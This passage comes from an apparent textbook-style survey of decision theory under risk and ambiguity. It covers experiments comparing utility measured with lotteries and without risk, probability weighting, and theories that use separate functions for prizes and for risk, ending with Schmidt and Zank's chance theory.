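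Of 27 subjects, 17 chose to bet on white after either mixed sequence, green then yellow or yellow then green. They could have done better by betting on green after the first sequence and yellow after the second. Whatever the box contains, the two sequences are equally likely, the fact behind von Neumann's trick for getting a fair toss from a biased coin. After a mixed sequence, subjects following this plan would therefore bet on green half the time and yellow half the time, and would win with a probability of exactly 50%, compared with 49% for betting on white.

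One more subject chose a different dominated plan, bringing the total to 18 of 27 subjects, or two thirds. Theories that satisfy monotonicity over lotteries, including Choquet and maxmin expected utility, permit none of these plans.

Kuzmics and colleagues then show that the 17 are also in trouble when acts yield prizes. Their argument needs two assumptions. The subject would rather bet on red than on white, since there are more red balls, and she doesn't care about the order in which the three balls come out of the unknown box. Write G and Y for those three balls, where the third decides bets on green and yellow. After a mixed sequence, the white plan wins on GYG, GYY, YGG and YGY if the ball from the known box is white. Now change it in two steps:

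1. For GYY and YGG, let the plan win on red instead of white. This is an improvement, because red is more likely.
2. Exchange GYY with red for YGY with red, and YGG with red for GYG with red. Only the order of the balls has changed, so the subject is indifferent.

The new plan, which bets on green after green-yellow and on yellow after yellow-green, wins on GYG and YGY whatever comes out of the known box, so she should strictly prefer it to the white plan. The argument never uses P2, and Kuzmics and colleagues check that the two assumptions allow Ellsberg's original choices.

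Defining acts over prizes can therefore accommodate the 17 subjects only if they disregarded what they were told about the draws. The sample of 27 people was small, and their task was harder than Ellsberg's. But confusion probably does not fully explain the result, because 15 of the 17 said they would also have bet on white if there had been no early draws. Only two of the nine subjects whose plans fitted expected utility said the same.

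### Assumptions that come with the lotteries

Trautmann and Wakker stress that the two doubtful assumptions behind two-stage acts, expected utility over lotteries and monotonicity, have nothing to do with ambiguity. They describe monotonicity as **backward induction**. To value an act, a person works out what the lottery under each event would be worth on its own, replaces the lottery with that value, and only then considers the uncertainty about the events.

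When an act yields sums of money, backward induction is harmless, since it requires only that more money in some event is no worse. When an act yields lotteries, it also requires Hugo to value the coin flip he gets if the ball is blue without regard to what he would have got if it had been yellow. People who choose a coin bet over a better-paid hedge don't seem to reason that way. They may be considering the coin and the ball together and asking how much they know about the odds.

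Trautmann and Wakker's reduced framework avoids both problems by replacing every lottery inside an act with a sum of money. They used it to test whether people are as averse to ambiguity when they stand to lose money as when they stand to win it.

Their subjects were 45 students at Tilburg University. The experimenters first had to find, for each student, a loss that was as bad as a gain of €10 was good. They offered a choice between two lotteries:

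| | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | €10 | €0 | €0 | −€20 |
| Right | €10 | €10 | a loss | −€20 |

The loss varied from €0 to €20 in steps of €2. The outer columns are the same for both lotteries and are there so that neither option is certain. Without them, the choice is between nothing and an even chance of gaining €10 or suffering the loss. Under expected utility, a student who is indifferent when the loss is €7 gives that loss a utility of −10, on a scale where €0 has utility 0 and a gain of €10 has utility 10.

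The students then chose between a bag with 50 red and 50 black chips and a bag with 100 red and black chips in unknown proportion. In some choices they could win €10, and in others they could lose the sum found in the first part. They made each choice twice, once with red as the favourable colour and once with black, so each student could make at most two ambiguity-averse choices for gains and two for losses.

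| Times the student chose the unknown bag | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28 | 21 |
| Once | 11 | 12 |
| Twice | 6 | 12 |

The students made an average of 1.49 ambiguity-averse choices for gains and 1.20 for losses, a difference significant at the 5% level. They were strongly averse to ambiguity for gains, but for losses their choices were not significantly different from those of people who don't care about ambiguity.

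This is a problem for Choquet and maxmin expected utility. In units of utility, a bet on gains yields 10 or 0, and a bet on losses yields 0 or −10, which is the same bet with 10 units subtracted in every event. Both theories imply that subtracting the same amount in every event never changes a ranking. With Hugo's weight of 0.4, the unknown bag is worth 4 and the known bag 5 for gains, and −6 and −5 for losses, so he should choose the known bag both times. Expected utility for lotteries and backward induction cannot be the cause of the problem, because no student saw a two-stage act, and the only lotteries they compared were of a kind for which expected utility works fairly well.

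The difference between the averages is modest and comes from one small experiment. The payment method also complicates the result. According to Trautmann and Wakker's *Online Appendix to Making the Anscombe-Aumann Approach to Ambiguity Suitable for Descriptive Applications* (2018), the computer picked one decision at random for each student, and one student in four then played it for money. A student who thought like Raiffa could have chosen the unknown bag for both red and black and let the random pick act as the coin. Only six did so for gains, so the rest either did not notice this hedge or did not value it.

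To fit the results, Trautmann and Wakker gave Schmeidler's theory separate capacities for gains and losses, and a factor that weights losses more heavily. This extends prospect theory, the best-known descriptive theory of risky choice, to acts that yield lotteries. They axiomatised the new theory in the two-stage set-up whose assumptions they had criticised, because experimenters can use the reduced framework to test the theory without those assumptions.

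Other theorists also still use lotteries as outcomes. In the **smooth ambiguity** theory, which Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, a person assigns probabilities to what the urn might contain. Suppose Hugo thinks it is equally likely to hold 20 or 80 blue balls. A bet on blue then has an expected utility of 0.2 or 0.8. If he takes the square roots of these, averages them and squares the result, the bet is worth 0.45. The hedge has an expected utility of 0.5 in both cases, so it is worth 0.5.

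Kemal Ozbek's *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (September 2026) extends this theory so that both the probabilities and the curve that Hugo applies before averaging can depend on how well off an act leaves him. Ozbek cites Trautmann and Wakker's experiment, among other findings, as motivation. He uses choices among lotteries to fix the utility scale, and can then transfer small amounts of utility between events to find out whether Hugo's beliefs or his attitude has changed. If the coin counts as part of the outcome, the hedge and the bet on heads are still the same act under Ozbek's theory when they pay the same prize, so it too rules out the coin bets that the Arizona students chose.

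## Experiments that measure utility with and without risk

Clara and Emil make the same choices among lotteries, but €50 is worth 0.6 to her and 0.36 to him. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to measure each person's utility both with lotteries and without risk, then compare the results. Decision analysts have made such comparisons since the 1970s. They usually calculated risky utility by assuming that people maximise expected utility, and they often found that it differed from riskless utility. But Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that risky utility also varied with how people were asked about lotteries, by as much as it differed from riskless utility. The difference between risky and riskless utility could therefore have come from wrongly assuming that people maximise expected utility.

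### Equal steps in money

In their 2007 experiment, Abdellaoui and colleagues used a method that works even if people distort probabilities. They interviewed 50 economics students in Cachan, near Paris, one at a time at a computer, and dropped three who had not understood the instructions. They paid each student a flat 150 francs (about $25), and the sums in the questions were hypothetical. The smallest sum was 1,000 francs (about $170), and the researchers measured utility from 5,000 francs (about $850) upward.

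The lottery part used the **trade-off method**, which measured Frida's utilities from bets on two horses. Here stated chances take the place of the horses. A student compares two lotteries:

- a 1/3 chance of 5,000 francs, and 2,000 francs otherwise
- a 1/3 chance of x francs, and 1,000 francs otherwise

The interviewer looks for the x that makes the two equally good, which was 8,048 francs on average. For a student who gives exactly this answer and maximises expected utility,

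⅓u(8,048) + ⅔u(1,000) = ⅓u(5,000) + ⅔u(2,000),

and therefore

u(8,048) − u(5,000) = 2 × [u(2,000) − u(1,000)].

The next question replaces the 5,000 francs with the x the student just gave and asks for a new x. The 1,000 and the 2,000 stay the same, so the right-hand side doesn't change, and the second step is as large in utility as the first. Six questions give six equal steps. If we set the utility of 5,000 francs at 0 and that of the last sum at 1, each step is 1/6.

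The other part of the interview involved no lotteries. The student looked at the first step, say from 5,000 to 8,048 francs, and named the sum they preferred to 8,048 francs by as much as they preferred 8,048 to 5,000. The student then took another step of the same strength from that sum, and so on up to the sixth step. Most economists since Pareto had refused to use such strength-of-preference judgments.

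| Utility | Average sum from lotteries (francs) | Average sum from judgments (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The two columns match in the first two rows by design. In both columns, the steps get larger as the sums rise, except that the second step in the lottery column is slightly smaller than the first. So an extra franc is generally worth less to someone who already has more, as Bernoulli thought. The columns differ slightly in each of the last five rows, but none of the differences is statistically significant.

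Suppose Emil gives the lottery answers in the middle column because he takes the square root of worth before averaging, with worth counted from 5,000 francs up. His six steps are then equal in the square root of worth but not in worth. The first covers 1/36 of the total worth and the last covers 11/36. When he judges strength of preference, he has to match the worth of the first step each time, so six steps take him only to about 12,500 francs. The students reached 30,161 francs on average, so their caution about lotteries did not come from taking the square root of worth as Emil does.

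The two methods may agree because their questions are nearly the same, as Abdellaoui and colleagues partly concede. In the lottery questions, students weigh a gain from one sum to the next against a fixed drawback, which is getting 1,000 francs instead of 2,000 if the better prize doesn't come up. To do this, they must already judge how much the gain matters. They might also have used the same rule of thumb in both parts, such as adding a bit more each time. So the researchers tried a different kind of question.

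### Probability weighting

They thought of this only after the first 13 interviews, so 34 students took part. Each named the sure sum that was as good as a 1/3 chance of their own top sum, with 5,000 francs otherwise. By expected utility, this sure sum has a utility of 1/3. Two further questions put the first answer in place of one of the prizes:

- A 1/3 chance of the first answer, with 5,000 francs otherwise, has a utility of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.
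- A 1/3 chance of the top sum, with the first answer otherwise, has a utility of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9.

The average answers were 7,047 francs for a utility of 1/9, 10,011 for 1/3 and 13,979 for 5/9. None differed significantly from the sums that the trade-off method gave for the same utilities.

The students then answered the same three questions with a chance of 2/3. Under expected utility, the first sure sum should now have a utility of 2/3. The trade-off method had assigned that utility to about 18,000 francs, but the students' average answer was 13,329 francs. All three average answers were below the trade-off method's values by far more than random error would explain. If we assume expected utility, the same people must have one utility function for money when the chance is 1/3 and another when it is 2/3.

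Abdellaoui and colleagues removed the contradiction with **probability weighting**, which is part of the prospect theory that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. A person who faces a chance p of a better prize x, and a worse prize y otherwise, values the lottery at

w(p)u(x) + (1 − w(p))u(y),

where w(p) is a weight that may differ from p. This is how Schmeidler's theory values a bet on the unknown urn, except that the weight now belongs to a stated chance. Experiments before 2007 had found that people tend to give small chances too much weight and large chances too little. On average, a chance of 1/3 keeps a weight of about 1/3, and a chance of 2/3 gets only about 0.51.

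Suppose that every euro is worth the same to someone who has these weights. She values a 1/3 chance of €90 at €30, so an analyst who assumes expected utility, with utility set to 0 at €0 and 1 at €90, correctly gives €30 a utility of 1/3. She values a 2/3 chance of €90 at 0.51 × 90 = €45.90. The analyst then gives €45.90 a utility of 2/3, when it should be 0.51, and wrongly concludes that euros above €45.90 are worth much less to her than those below it.

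With the weight of 0.51, the students' three sure sums have utilities of 0.51, 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26 and 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.51 = 0.76. Under the trade-off method, a utility of 0.51 corresponds to about 14,500 francs, much closer to the students' answer of 13,329. After this correction, none of the three answers differs significantly from its trade-off counterpart.

The trade-off answers themselves need no correction. With weights, the equation for a step becomes

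w(⅓) × [u(8,048) − u(5,000)] = (1 − w(⅓)) × [u(2,000) − u(1,000)],

and since the weight is the same in every question, the steps are still equal.

To compare the curves as a whole, the researchers also fitted a power function to each student's answers. A power of 1 gives a straight line, and lower powers, including negative ones, give curves that bend more. A power of 0 stands for Bernoulli's logarithm.

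| Method | Median power |
|---|---|
| Trade-off | 0.77 |
| Strength of preference | 0.64 |
| Sure sums, chance of 1/3 | 0.88 |
| Sure sums, chance of 2/3, expected utility | −0.33 |
| Sure sums, chance of 2/3, weighted as 0.51 | 0.77 |

If this is right, the students' caution came more from how they treated the chance of winning than from how little the last few thousand francs mattered to them. Bernoulli's claim that money has diminishing worth still holds, and the function recovered from lotteries does measure that worth. But his rule that people value a gamble at its average worth fails, because the students valued gambles with a 2/3 chance of winning at well below the average.

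### Agreement on average

The finding concerns averages over a few dozen people, so the two methods could still disagree about nearly every individual. Abdellaoui and colleagues also tried to analyse each student separately, but the answers were too noisy to give significant results, and they did not report that analysis. The powers fitted to the judgments had a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 2.04, so some students' curves bent sharply one way and some the other.

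The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the two methods agree. At the top of the scale, the judgments averaged 3,351 francs more than the lottery answers, a gap of 12%. Individual answers varied so much that this gap was not statistically significant in a sample of 47 people. The researchers replied that their tests did detect the failure of expected utility at 2/3, but that effect was much bigger. They suspect that the gap at the top arose because students may have given too much weight to the first step, which they used as the standard for every later judgment. That would raise the judged sums without changing the shape of the curve very much.

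The weight of 0.51 is open to a similar objection, because the researchers used it for everyone and did not measure it for these students. But they took it from earlier experiments, so they did not choose it to make the curves meet.

The sums were hypothetical because utility is close to a straight line over small sums, so only large ones reveal its shape, and it would be too expensive to give 47 people a chance to win 27,000 francs each. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite surveys in which real payments made little difference to simple choices. They also had one precedent in medicine, a 1999 study in which Stalmeier and Bezembinder compared judgments and lotteries about how much of the time a person suffers from migraine. The two methods gave similar utilities once the researchers allowed for probability weighting. This is encouraging for the hospital that wants to use its patients' answers about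 risky operations to value safe treatments, provided it corrects for the weighting.

### Drinks and snacks

Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019), in *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, replaced the hypothetical money with real goods and the judgments with choices. Sixty people at New York University each picked a favourite drink and a favourite snack, such as milk and chocolates, and received eight of each to keep. Each person then made 308 choices about gaining more of these items or losing some, and answered some test questions. At the end, the experimenters carried out one choice picked at random.

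In the riskless choices, a person might choose between gaining four milks with four chocolates and one milk with seven chocolates. Enough of these choices trace out an **indifference curve**, a line through all the combinations that the person finds equally good. The line bows in towards zero if the person likes a mixture. The risky choices involved the same goods, with options such as a sure milk plus a 40% chance of four chocolates, or a sure milk plus a 10% chance of seven.

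For gains, both kinds of choice fitted a utility function that flattens as the quantities grow, with estimated powers of about 0.62 under risk and 0.74 without it. For losses under risk, people took the riskier option in just over half the choices, compared with about a third for gains. Prospect theory explains this by assuming that each further loss hurts less than the one before. If so, a person who has to give up eight items should prefer to lose eight of one kind rather than four of each. But without risk, people preferred to spread the loss across both goods, just as they preferred mixtures when gaining. Of the 60 people, 32 showed prospect theory's pattern under risk, but only 12 showed it without risk.

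Chung and colleagues then asked whether people whose utility bends more under risk also have more strongly bowed indifference curves. They could estimate both for 41 people for gains and 51 for losses. The correlations were 0.18 for gains and 0.12 for losses, and neither was significant. These estimates already allowed for probability weighting, so the correction that removed the difference between the two kinds of utility in 2007 doesn't remove it here.

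With samples this small, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to count as significant, so the data don't rule out a modest link. A more serious question is whether an indifference curve can show how much someone values each extra chocolate. Squaring the utility of every combination leaves their order unchanged, and so leaves the curve unchanged too. To estimate a power for chocolates from the curve, Chung and colleagues have to assume that the utility of a combination is the sum of a utility for the drinks and a utility for the snacks. But someone may like four of each because milk goes well with chocolate, even if they would value the seventh chocolate as much as the first. The researchers chose goods for which they expected such effects to be ordinary, but even ordinary effects would weaken the correlation.

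They acknowledge that a traditional economist, who treats riskless utility as only a ranking, would not have compared the two curves. The comparison is still relevant to economists who apply prospect theory's curve to ordinary shopping, because the theory's prediction about losses was wrong for most participants.

### Payments on two dates

Choices between packages that pay some money now and some later involve no risk, but they can still reveal a cardinal utility function. In the standard model, the value of a package is u(y) + d × u(x), where y is the payment now, x is the later payment and d is a weight for the delay. Because this formula adds utilities, as the formula for lotteries does, the utilities have to be cardinal.

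Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?*, compared the two formulas in the same people. They used the answers of 65 of 68 students in Rotterdam. Each student named the sure sum they valued as much as a coin flip between two sums, and the immediate sum they valued as much as two dated payments together. The questions were hypothetical, with amounts up to €1,000 for lotteries and €500 for single dated payments.

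The median student valued €300 in a year's time at €271.50 now. When another question added an immediate €100 to the €300, the median answer rose by exactly €100, to €371.50, so each extra euro seems to have counted the same. The curve fitted to the students' lottery answers predicts about €400 instead. On that curve, each extra euro received at the same date adds less utility, so a single payment now must be larger to match money spread over two dates.

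In Paris the researchers analysed data from 50 of 52 students, used sums up to €200, and gave each student a 1 in 20 chance of playing out one of the questions about gains for real. They also changed the probability in the main lottery questions to 1/4 and the delay to six months. Utility for gains was again curved when measured with lotteries and nearly linear when measured with dated payments.

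Cheung (2019), in *Eliciting Utility Curvature in Time Preference*, objects that questions about lotteries and questions about dated payments are not quite comparable. The sure sum that a person values as much as a lottery always lies between its two prizes, but the immediate sum they value as much as two dated payments can be larger than either payment. The two measurements therefore cover different ranges of money.

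His own experiment, with 122 students in Sydney, used the same amounts in questions about lotteries and questions about dated payments. In the lottery questions, the safer option paid A$20 or A$17 and the riskier one A$38 or A$1. Both options had the same chance of paying the higher prize, which rose from 10% to 100% over ten choices. Someone with a straight-line utility takes the safer option in the first four choices, and the median student took it in six. In the dated questions, each option paid both of its sums, either A$17 in a week and A$20 later or A$1 in a week and A$38 later. The gap between the two dates shrank from 27 weeks to none.

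In another list, students who waited got the balanced package, A$17 in a week and A$20 later, instead of A$33 in a week and A$2 later. In both lists, a student who waits gives up A$16 in a week for A$18 later. If her utility is a straight line, it doesn't matter which package is balanced, so she starts to wait at the same delay in each list. If each extra dollar on the same date is worth less to her than the last, she leans towards the balanced package in both.

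Students leaned that way, but only slightly. They made 20 choices in each type of list, and the median student chose the earlier money 13 times when it came in the balanced package and 11.5 times when it didn't. The difference was highly statistically significant.

The three experiments report curvature on different scales. The table below converts their estimates into the share of a sum's utility (or disutility, for losses) that comes from its first half. Linear utility gives 0.50, and Clara's function gives 0.60. For Rotterdam and Paris, the sum is the largest one in the questions. The choice of sum doesn't matter for Sydney, because a power function gives the same share for any sum.

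| | From lotteries | From dated payments |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, gains | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Paris, gains | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Sydney, gains | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Rotterdam, losses | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Paris, losses | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The Rotterdam and Paris estimates allow for probability weighting, but the Sydney figure for lotteries assumes expected utility. When Cheung allowed for weighting, the lottery curve became less bent but remained much more bent than the curve for dated payments.

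A student's utility curve estimated from lotteries also did not predict the same student's curve estimated from choices over time. In Rotterdam the correlation between the two estimates was 0.14 for gains and −0.12 for losses. In Paris it was −0.04 and 0.05, and in Sydney all the correlations between estimates from lotteries and estimates from dated payments were below 0.11. The students in Rotterdam and Paris also disliked losses more than they liked gains of the same size, and this difference was larger in lotteries than in choices over time. Its size for a student in one setting was hardly related to its size in the other.

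The mismatch matters because economists often use lotteries to correct their estimates of how impatient people are. Cheung estimated that the students discounted the future by about 62% a year under the assumption of straight-line utility. Correcting with the curve from dated payments hardly changed this estimate, but correcting with the curve from lotteries cut it to 6.5%. The lottery-based correction matched only 68% of individual students' choices between dated payments, compared with 89% for the correction based on dated payments.

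### Why the answers differ

For gains, all these experiments found that utility is at least as curved with risk as without it when the analyst assumes expected utility. Correcting for probability weighting removed the difference in the 2007 experiment but not in the later ones. However, the later experiments did not ask people to judge strength of preference. They inferred riskless utility from trade-offs between goods or between dates, and each kind of trade-off brings in factors other than strength of preference.

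In experiments that pay people at different dates, a person gets both payments, whereas the outcomes of a lottery exclude each other, as Samuelson stressed, so someone who flips a coin for €100 may end up with nothing. A person who gets €1 next week and €38 in the spring has €39, and it isn't obvious why she should want the two sums to be equal. She also doesn't have to spend the money on the day it arrives. A student with savings can buy lunch next week whatever the experimenter pays her then. This could make utility over dates look linear even if her marginal utility from what she buys diminishes quickly.

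Cheung doubts that his students were just shifting money around. If they had been, their choices would have reflected bank interest rates, not a rate of 60% a year. But he also found that how straight the utility curve looks depends on the formula used. Suppose the utility of a payment is its square root. Then $100 today is worth 10, while $50 today and $50 tomorrow is worth 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.14, so a person would much prefer to have half her money delayed by a day. Almost no one would, so a formula that adds up the utilities of separate payments almost has to give a nearly straight line. Pavlo Blavatskyy, who raised this objection, proposed applying utility to the running total of payments instead. His formula fitted the Sydney choices better, and under it the first half of a sum carries 0.58 of the sum's utility, which is closer to the 0.73 from lotteries but still well short of it.

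The size of the sums may matter too. The 2007 questions ran to thousands of dollars, a range over which the value of each extra dollar plausibly falls. In Sydney the largest prize was A$38, and for almost everyone the second A$19 is worth nearly as much as the first, so we should expect a nearly straight riskless curve. The strong bend in the lottery curve probably reflects a dislike of the gamble itself. If so, small lotteries are a poor way to measure the value of money.

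Some of the missing correlation may be due to noise. When the Rotterdam researchers repeated a choice, students gave the same answer 96.5% of the time for dated payments and 91% for lotteries. Errors in each person's two estimates weaken the correlation between the estimates, even if both measure the same utility function.

Psychologists have tested that possibility by fitting models jointly to choices between risky payments and choices between payments at different dates. *Exploring the Concept of Utility* reports three experiments in which many participants needed separate value functions (utility functions on money) for the two kinds of choice, and about as many did not. In 2018 Luckman and colleagues found that one model could account for both kinds of choice, but their participants were psychology students who received course credit instead of money.

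Fidanoski, Dixit and Ortmann (2025) repeated the test for the Institute for Replication in *Risky Intertemporal Choices Have A Common Value Function*. Paying participants according to a randomly chosen decision rather than a flat fee made no significant difference to the group's choices. Risky and dated choices did differ significantly, but the model that fitted individuals best had one value function for both and a separate choice function for each. A choice function turns a difference in value into a probability of picking the better option. On this account, a person values €50 the same way in both settings but acts on that value more consistently in one of them. This is hard to reconcile with the results from Rotterdam, Paris and Sydney, where the average curves differed. Fidanoski and colleagues also found that their result was sensitive to the prior assumptions in their statistical analysis.

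## Theories that keep two functions, one for prizes and one for risk

In most of the experiments with money, utility curves bent more sharply when measured with lotteries than with riskless choices. Several theories allow for this by giving a person two functions, one for what a prize is worth to her and one for how she treats risk. The theories differ in which function they apply to which choice, and some permit choices that few people would defend.

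### Relative risk attitude

Dyer and Sarin (1982), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, measure a person's attitude to risk by comparing her risky utility with her riskless utility. Their 1981 working paper of the same title opens with an example. Suppose someone is indifferent between three oranges and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble yields four oranges on average, so economists would call her risk-averse. But suppose she also judges that going from none to three matters as much as going from three to eight. Three oranges are then halfway in worth between none and eight, so she values the gamble at exactly the average worth of its prizes. Dyer and Sarin call her relatively risk neutral, because the falling worth of extra oranges explains all of her caution.

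In general, let v be the riskless utility, which comes from judgments of strength of preference, and let u be the risky utility. Both rise with the prize, so we can write one as an increasing function of the other:

u(x) = g(v(x)).

A person's **relative risk attitude** is the curvature of g. She is relatively risk-neutral if g is a straight line and relatively risk-averse if it flattens. Clara and Emil have the same u, but Clara's g is a straight line and Emil's is a square root, so only Emil is relatively risk-averse.

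The usual measure of bend, due to John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow, is minus the second derivative divided by the first. Write r_u, r_v and r_g for the bends of the three functions. Differentiating u(x) = g(v(x)) twice gives

u′ = g′(v) · v′ and u″ = g″(v) · (v′)² + g′(v) · v″,

and dividing the two gives

r_u(x) = r_v(x) + v′(x) · r_g(v(x)).

A person's caution about gambles on oranges is therefore the sum of two parts, one from the falling worth of each extra orange and the other from her attitude to risks in worth. The factor v′ expresses the second part in terms of oranges. The two parts can cancel. For example, if the worth of money to someone is its square root, but she values gambles at their average payoff, her g must be the square function. The usual measure classes her as risk neutral, but she is relatively risk-prone.

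David Bell and Howard Raiffa argued that a rational person's r_g should be the same at every level of worth. In that case g is either a straight line or an exponential, such as −e^(−kv) for someone relatively risk-averse, and adding the same amount of worth to every prize never changes her choice. Emil doesn't meet this condition. He finds an even chance of a worth of 0 or 1 as good as a sure 0.25. If every worth rises by 1, he finds the even chance of 1 or 2 as good as a sure 1.46, whereas with a constant r_g the sure amount would be 1.25.

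Dyer and Sarin saw a practical use for g. A car buyer can answer questions about lotteries over the car's price, but hardly about lotteries over its looks. An analyst could work out g from the answers about price and apply it to the value the buyer places on the looks. This assumes that a person has the same relative risk attitude to everything, which Dyer and Sarin offered as a conjecture. Later experiments found that a person's attitude could differ between attributes.

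The harder problem is finding v. Analysts could infer it from choices among lotteries, but only by assuming that g is a straight line. They could ask how much the person would pay to exchange one prize for a better one, but this brings in money as a second good and works only if the values of the prizes and the money add up. The only method left is introspection, which observed choices cannot check.

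Dyer and Sarin use u for every choice that involves a gamble, so a person who fits their theory maximises expected utility. Their v may explain why she chooses as she does, but it never changes a choice between gambles. Allais's problem is therefore as serious for their theory as it was for von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

### A bonus for certainty

To explain Allais's choices, the second function has to affect choices between a sure prize and a gamble. Economists have long used "utility of gambling" to mean pleasure or displeasure at risk itself, which Harsanyi wanted to keep apart from the utility of prizes. *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker 2004) turns the idea into a theory. A person values a sure prize x at v(x), and any lottery with more than one possible prize at its expected utility, calculated with a different function u. Her preferences are complete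 and transitive, but the independence axiom applies only when all the lotteries are risky.

Their example uses Allais's problem in dollars. A person with $10,000 in the bank values a sure gain of x at ln(x + 10,000) − ln(10,000), and takes 5% off this value whenever the prize is part of a gamble.

| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 4.62 |
| 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing | 4.49 |
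| 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 0.48 |
| 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | 0.59 |

She chooses the sure million in the first pair and the riskier option in the second, as Allais expected. Without the 5% deduction, the riskier option in the first pair would be worth 4.73, and she would choose it.

This explanation has a drawback when a gamble has no bad prizes. Suppose Ida values a sure sum of x euros at x + 5 and a gamble at its average payoff. A sure €100 is worth 105 to her. An even chance of €101 or €102 is worth 101.5, so she takes the €100, although either outcome of the gamble would have given her more money. She would even refuse a free ticket with a 1% chance of an extra €100, because €100 with the ticket is worth 101 to her and €100 without it is worth 105.

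A smaller bonus does not solve the problem. For any prize x between the best and the worst, stochastic dominance requires that a gamble that yields x except for a tiny chance of something better be preferred to x. As the chance shrinks, the value of the gamble approaches u(x), so v(x) cannot be greater than u(x). The same argument with a tiny chance of something worse shows that v(x) cannot be less than u(x). The two functions must therefore agree on every prize between the best and the worst. A difference at the best or worst prize would not affect any choice, so the theory reduces to expected utility. Diecidue and colleagues show that the result also holds if people value gambles according to most alternatives to expected utility, including prospect theory.

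People sometimes choose dominated options. Diecidue and colleagues mention roulette players who bet the same stake on odd and on even. The two bets cancel out unless the ball lands on zero, when the player loses both. With €10 on each, the average loss is 54 cents, so a player who gets a euro's worth of pleasure from playing will place the bets. A person can also have sensible reasons to prefer a sure sum, for example if she has to sign a contract to take the gamble or wants to settle her plans now.

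But these are special cases. Bleichrodt and Schmidt (2002), in *A Context-Dependent Model of the Gambling Effect*, cite a review which found that very few people choose a dominated option when the dominance is obvious. Ida's choice of €100 is such a case, since both prizes in the gamble are obviously larger. In Bleichrodt and Schmidt's theory, a person therefore uses v for both options if either is a sure prize, and u for both if both are gambles, instead of following the earlier rule. She never compares a number from one function with a number from the other, so she respects dominance as long as both functions rise with the prize.

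What she may lose is transitivity. Suppose Karl uses v(x) = √x when a sure sum is on offer and u(x) = x when it isn't, and consider three options:

- P is an even chance of €100 or nothing.
- Q is an even chance of €81 or €9.
- The sure option is €30.

Karl prefers P to Q because its average payoff is €50 against €45. He prefers Q to the €30 because the average of the square roots of Q's prizes is 6, and √30 is about 5.5. He prefers the €30 to P because the average of the square roots of P's prizes is 5. If he starts with the €30, he will pay a little to swap it for Q, a little more to swap Q for P, and more again to get his €30 back. Bleichrodt and Schmidt prove that ruling out such cycles makes the two functions the same, which reduces the theory to expected utility.

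| Theory | Two sure prizes | A sure prize and a gamble | Two gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyer and Sarin | v for both | u for both | u for both |
| Diecidue and colleagues | v for both | v for the prize, u for the gamble | u for both |
| Bleichrodt and Schmidt | v for both | v for both | u for both |

Bleichrodt and Schmidt point to experiments by Graham Loomes and others in which the most common cycles are ones their theory allows. But Ulrich Schmidt, who co-wrote both theories of gambling, later said in a paper with Horst Zank that the cycles experimenters had reported run in the opposite direction.

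### Chance theory

*Chance theory* (Schmidt and Zank, 2022) keeps both dominance and transitivity. Its example is an employee with a fixed salary and a possible bonus who has to book a hotel today for next month. She can afford four stars from the salary but five stars only with the bonus. If she cannot cancel the booking, she chooses the four-star hotel, because she can plan with the salary now but not with the bonus.

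Schmidt and Zank accordingly split every lottery into its worst prize y, which the person is sure to get at least, and the possible improvements on it, which they call chances. A lottery that pays y + cᵢ with probability pᵢ is worth

v(y) + p₂u(c₂) + … + pₙu(cₙ),

where u(0) = 0. Suppose Lena has v(y) = y and u(c) = 0.8c, so that a euro she can count on is worth 1 and a euro she may get on top is worth 0.8, multiplied by its probability. The even chance of €101 or €102 is worth 101 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 101.4 to her. She prefers it to a sure €100, so she avoids Ida's mistake.

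To guarantee this for everyone, v must rise at least as fast everywhere as u does at its steepest. Suppose we raise the worst prize y by a small amount e and leave the better prize, which has probability p, unchanged. The person gains v(y + e) − v(y), but the gap c between the prizes shrinks by e, so she also loses p × [u(c) − u(c − e)]. Because the lottery has improved, the gain must exceed the loss for every p, even one close to 1. Lena's functions meet the condition because 1 is more than 0.8.

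Schmidt and Zank derive the formula for acts that yield sums of money, with at least three states and no stated probabilities. Their axioms are:

1. Ordering, continuity, and a monotonicity condition that more money in any state is better.
2. Worst-outcome segregation: if two changes in the worst prize offset the same change in the improvements, they offset each other's counterparts in every other comparison, whichever state yields the worst prize.
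3. Trade-off consistency for chances: among acts with their worst prize in the same state, steps between improvements that are equally large in one measurement are equally large in every other.

The last condition is the one Frida's choices satisfied, but applied to improvements instead of whole prizes. It yields the person's probabilities as well as u.

The theory allows Allais's choices if u flattens enough. Suppose v is 0 for nothing and 1 for 100 million francs, and u is 0.8 for an improvement of 100 million and 0.9 for one of 500 million. Then the certain 100 million is worth 1 and the riskier option is worth 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.802. In the second pair, the 11% chance of 100 million is worth 0.088 and the 10% chance of 500 million is worth 0.09. The theory rules out the opposite pattern. For anyone who turns down the certain 100 million, 0.89u(100) + 0.10u(500) must exceed v(100)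 − v(0), which is at least u(100). Then 0.10u(500) is more than 0.11u(100), so they must take the riskier option in the second pair too.

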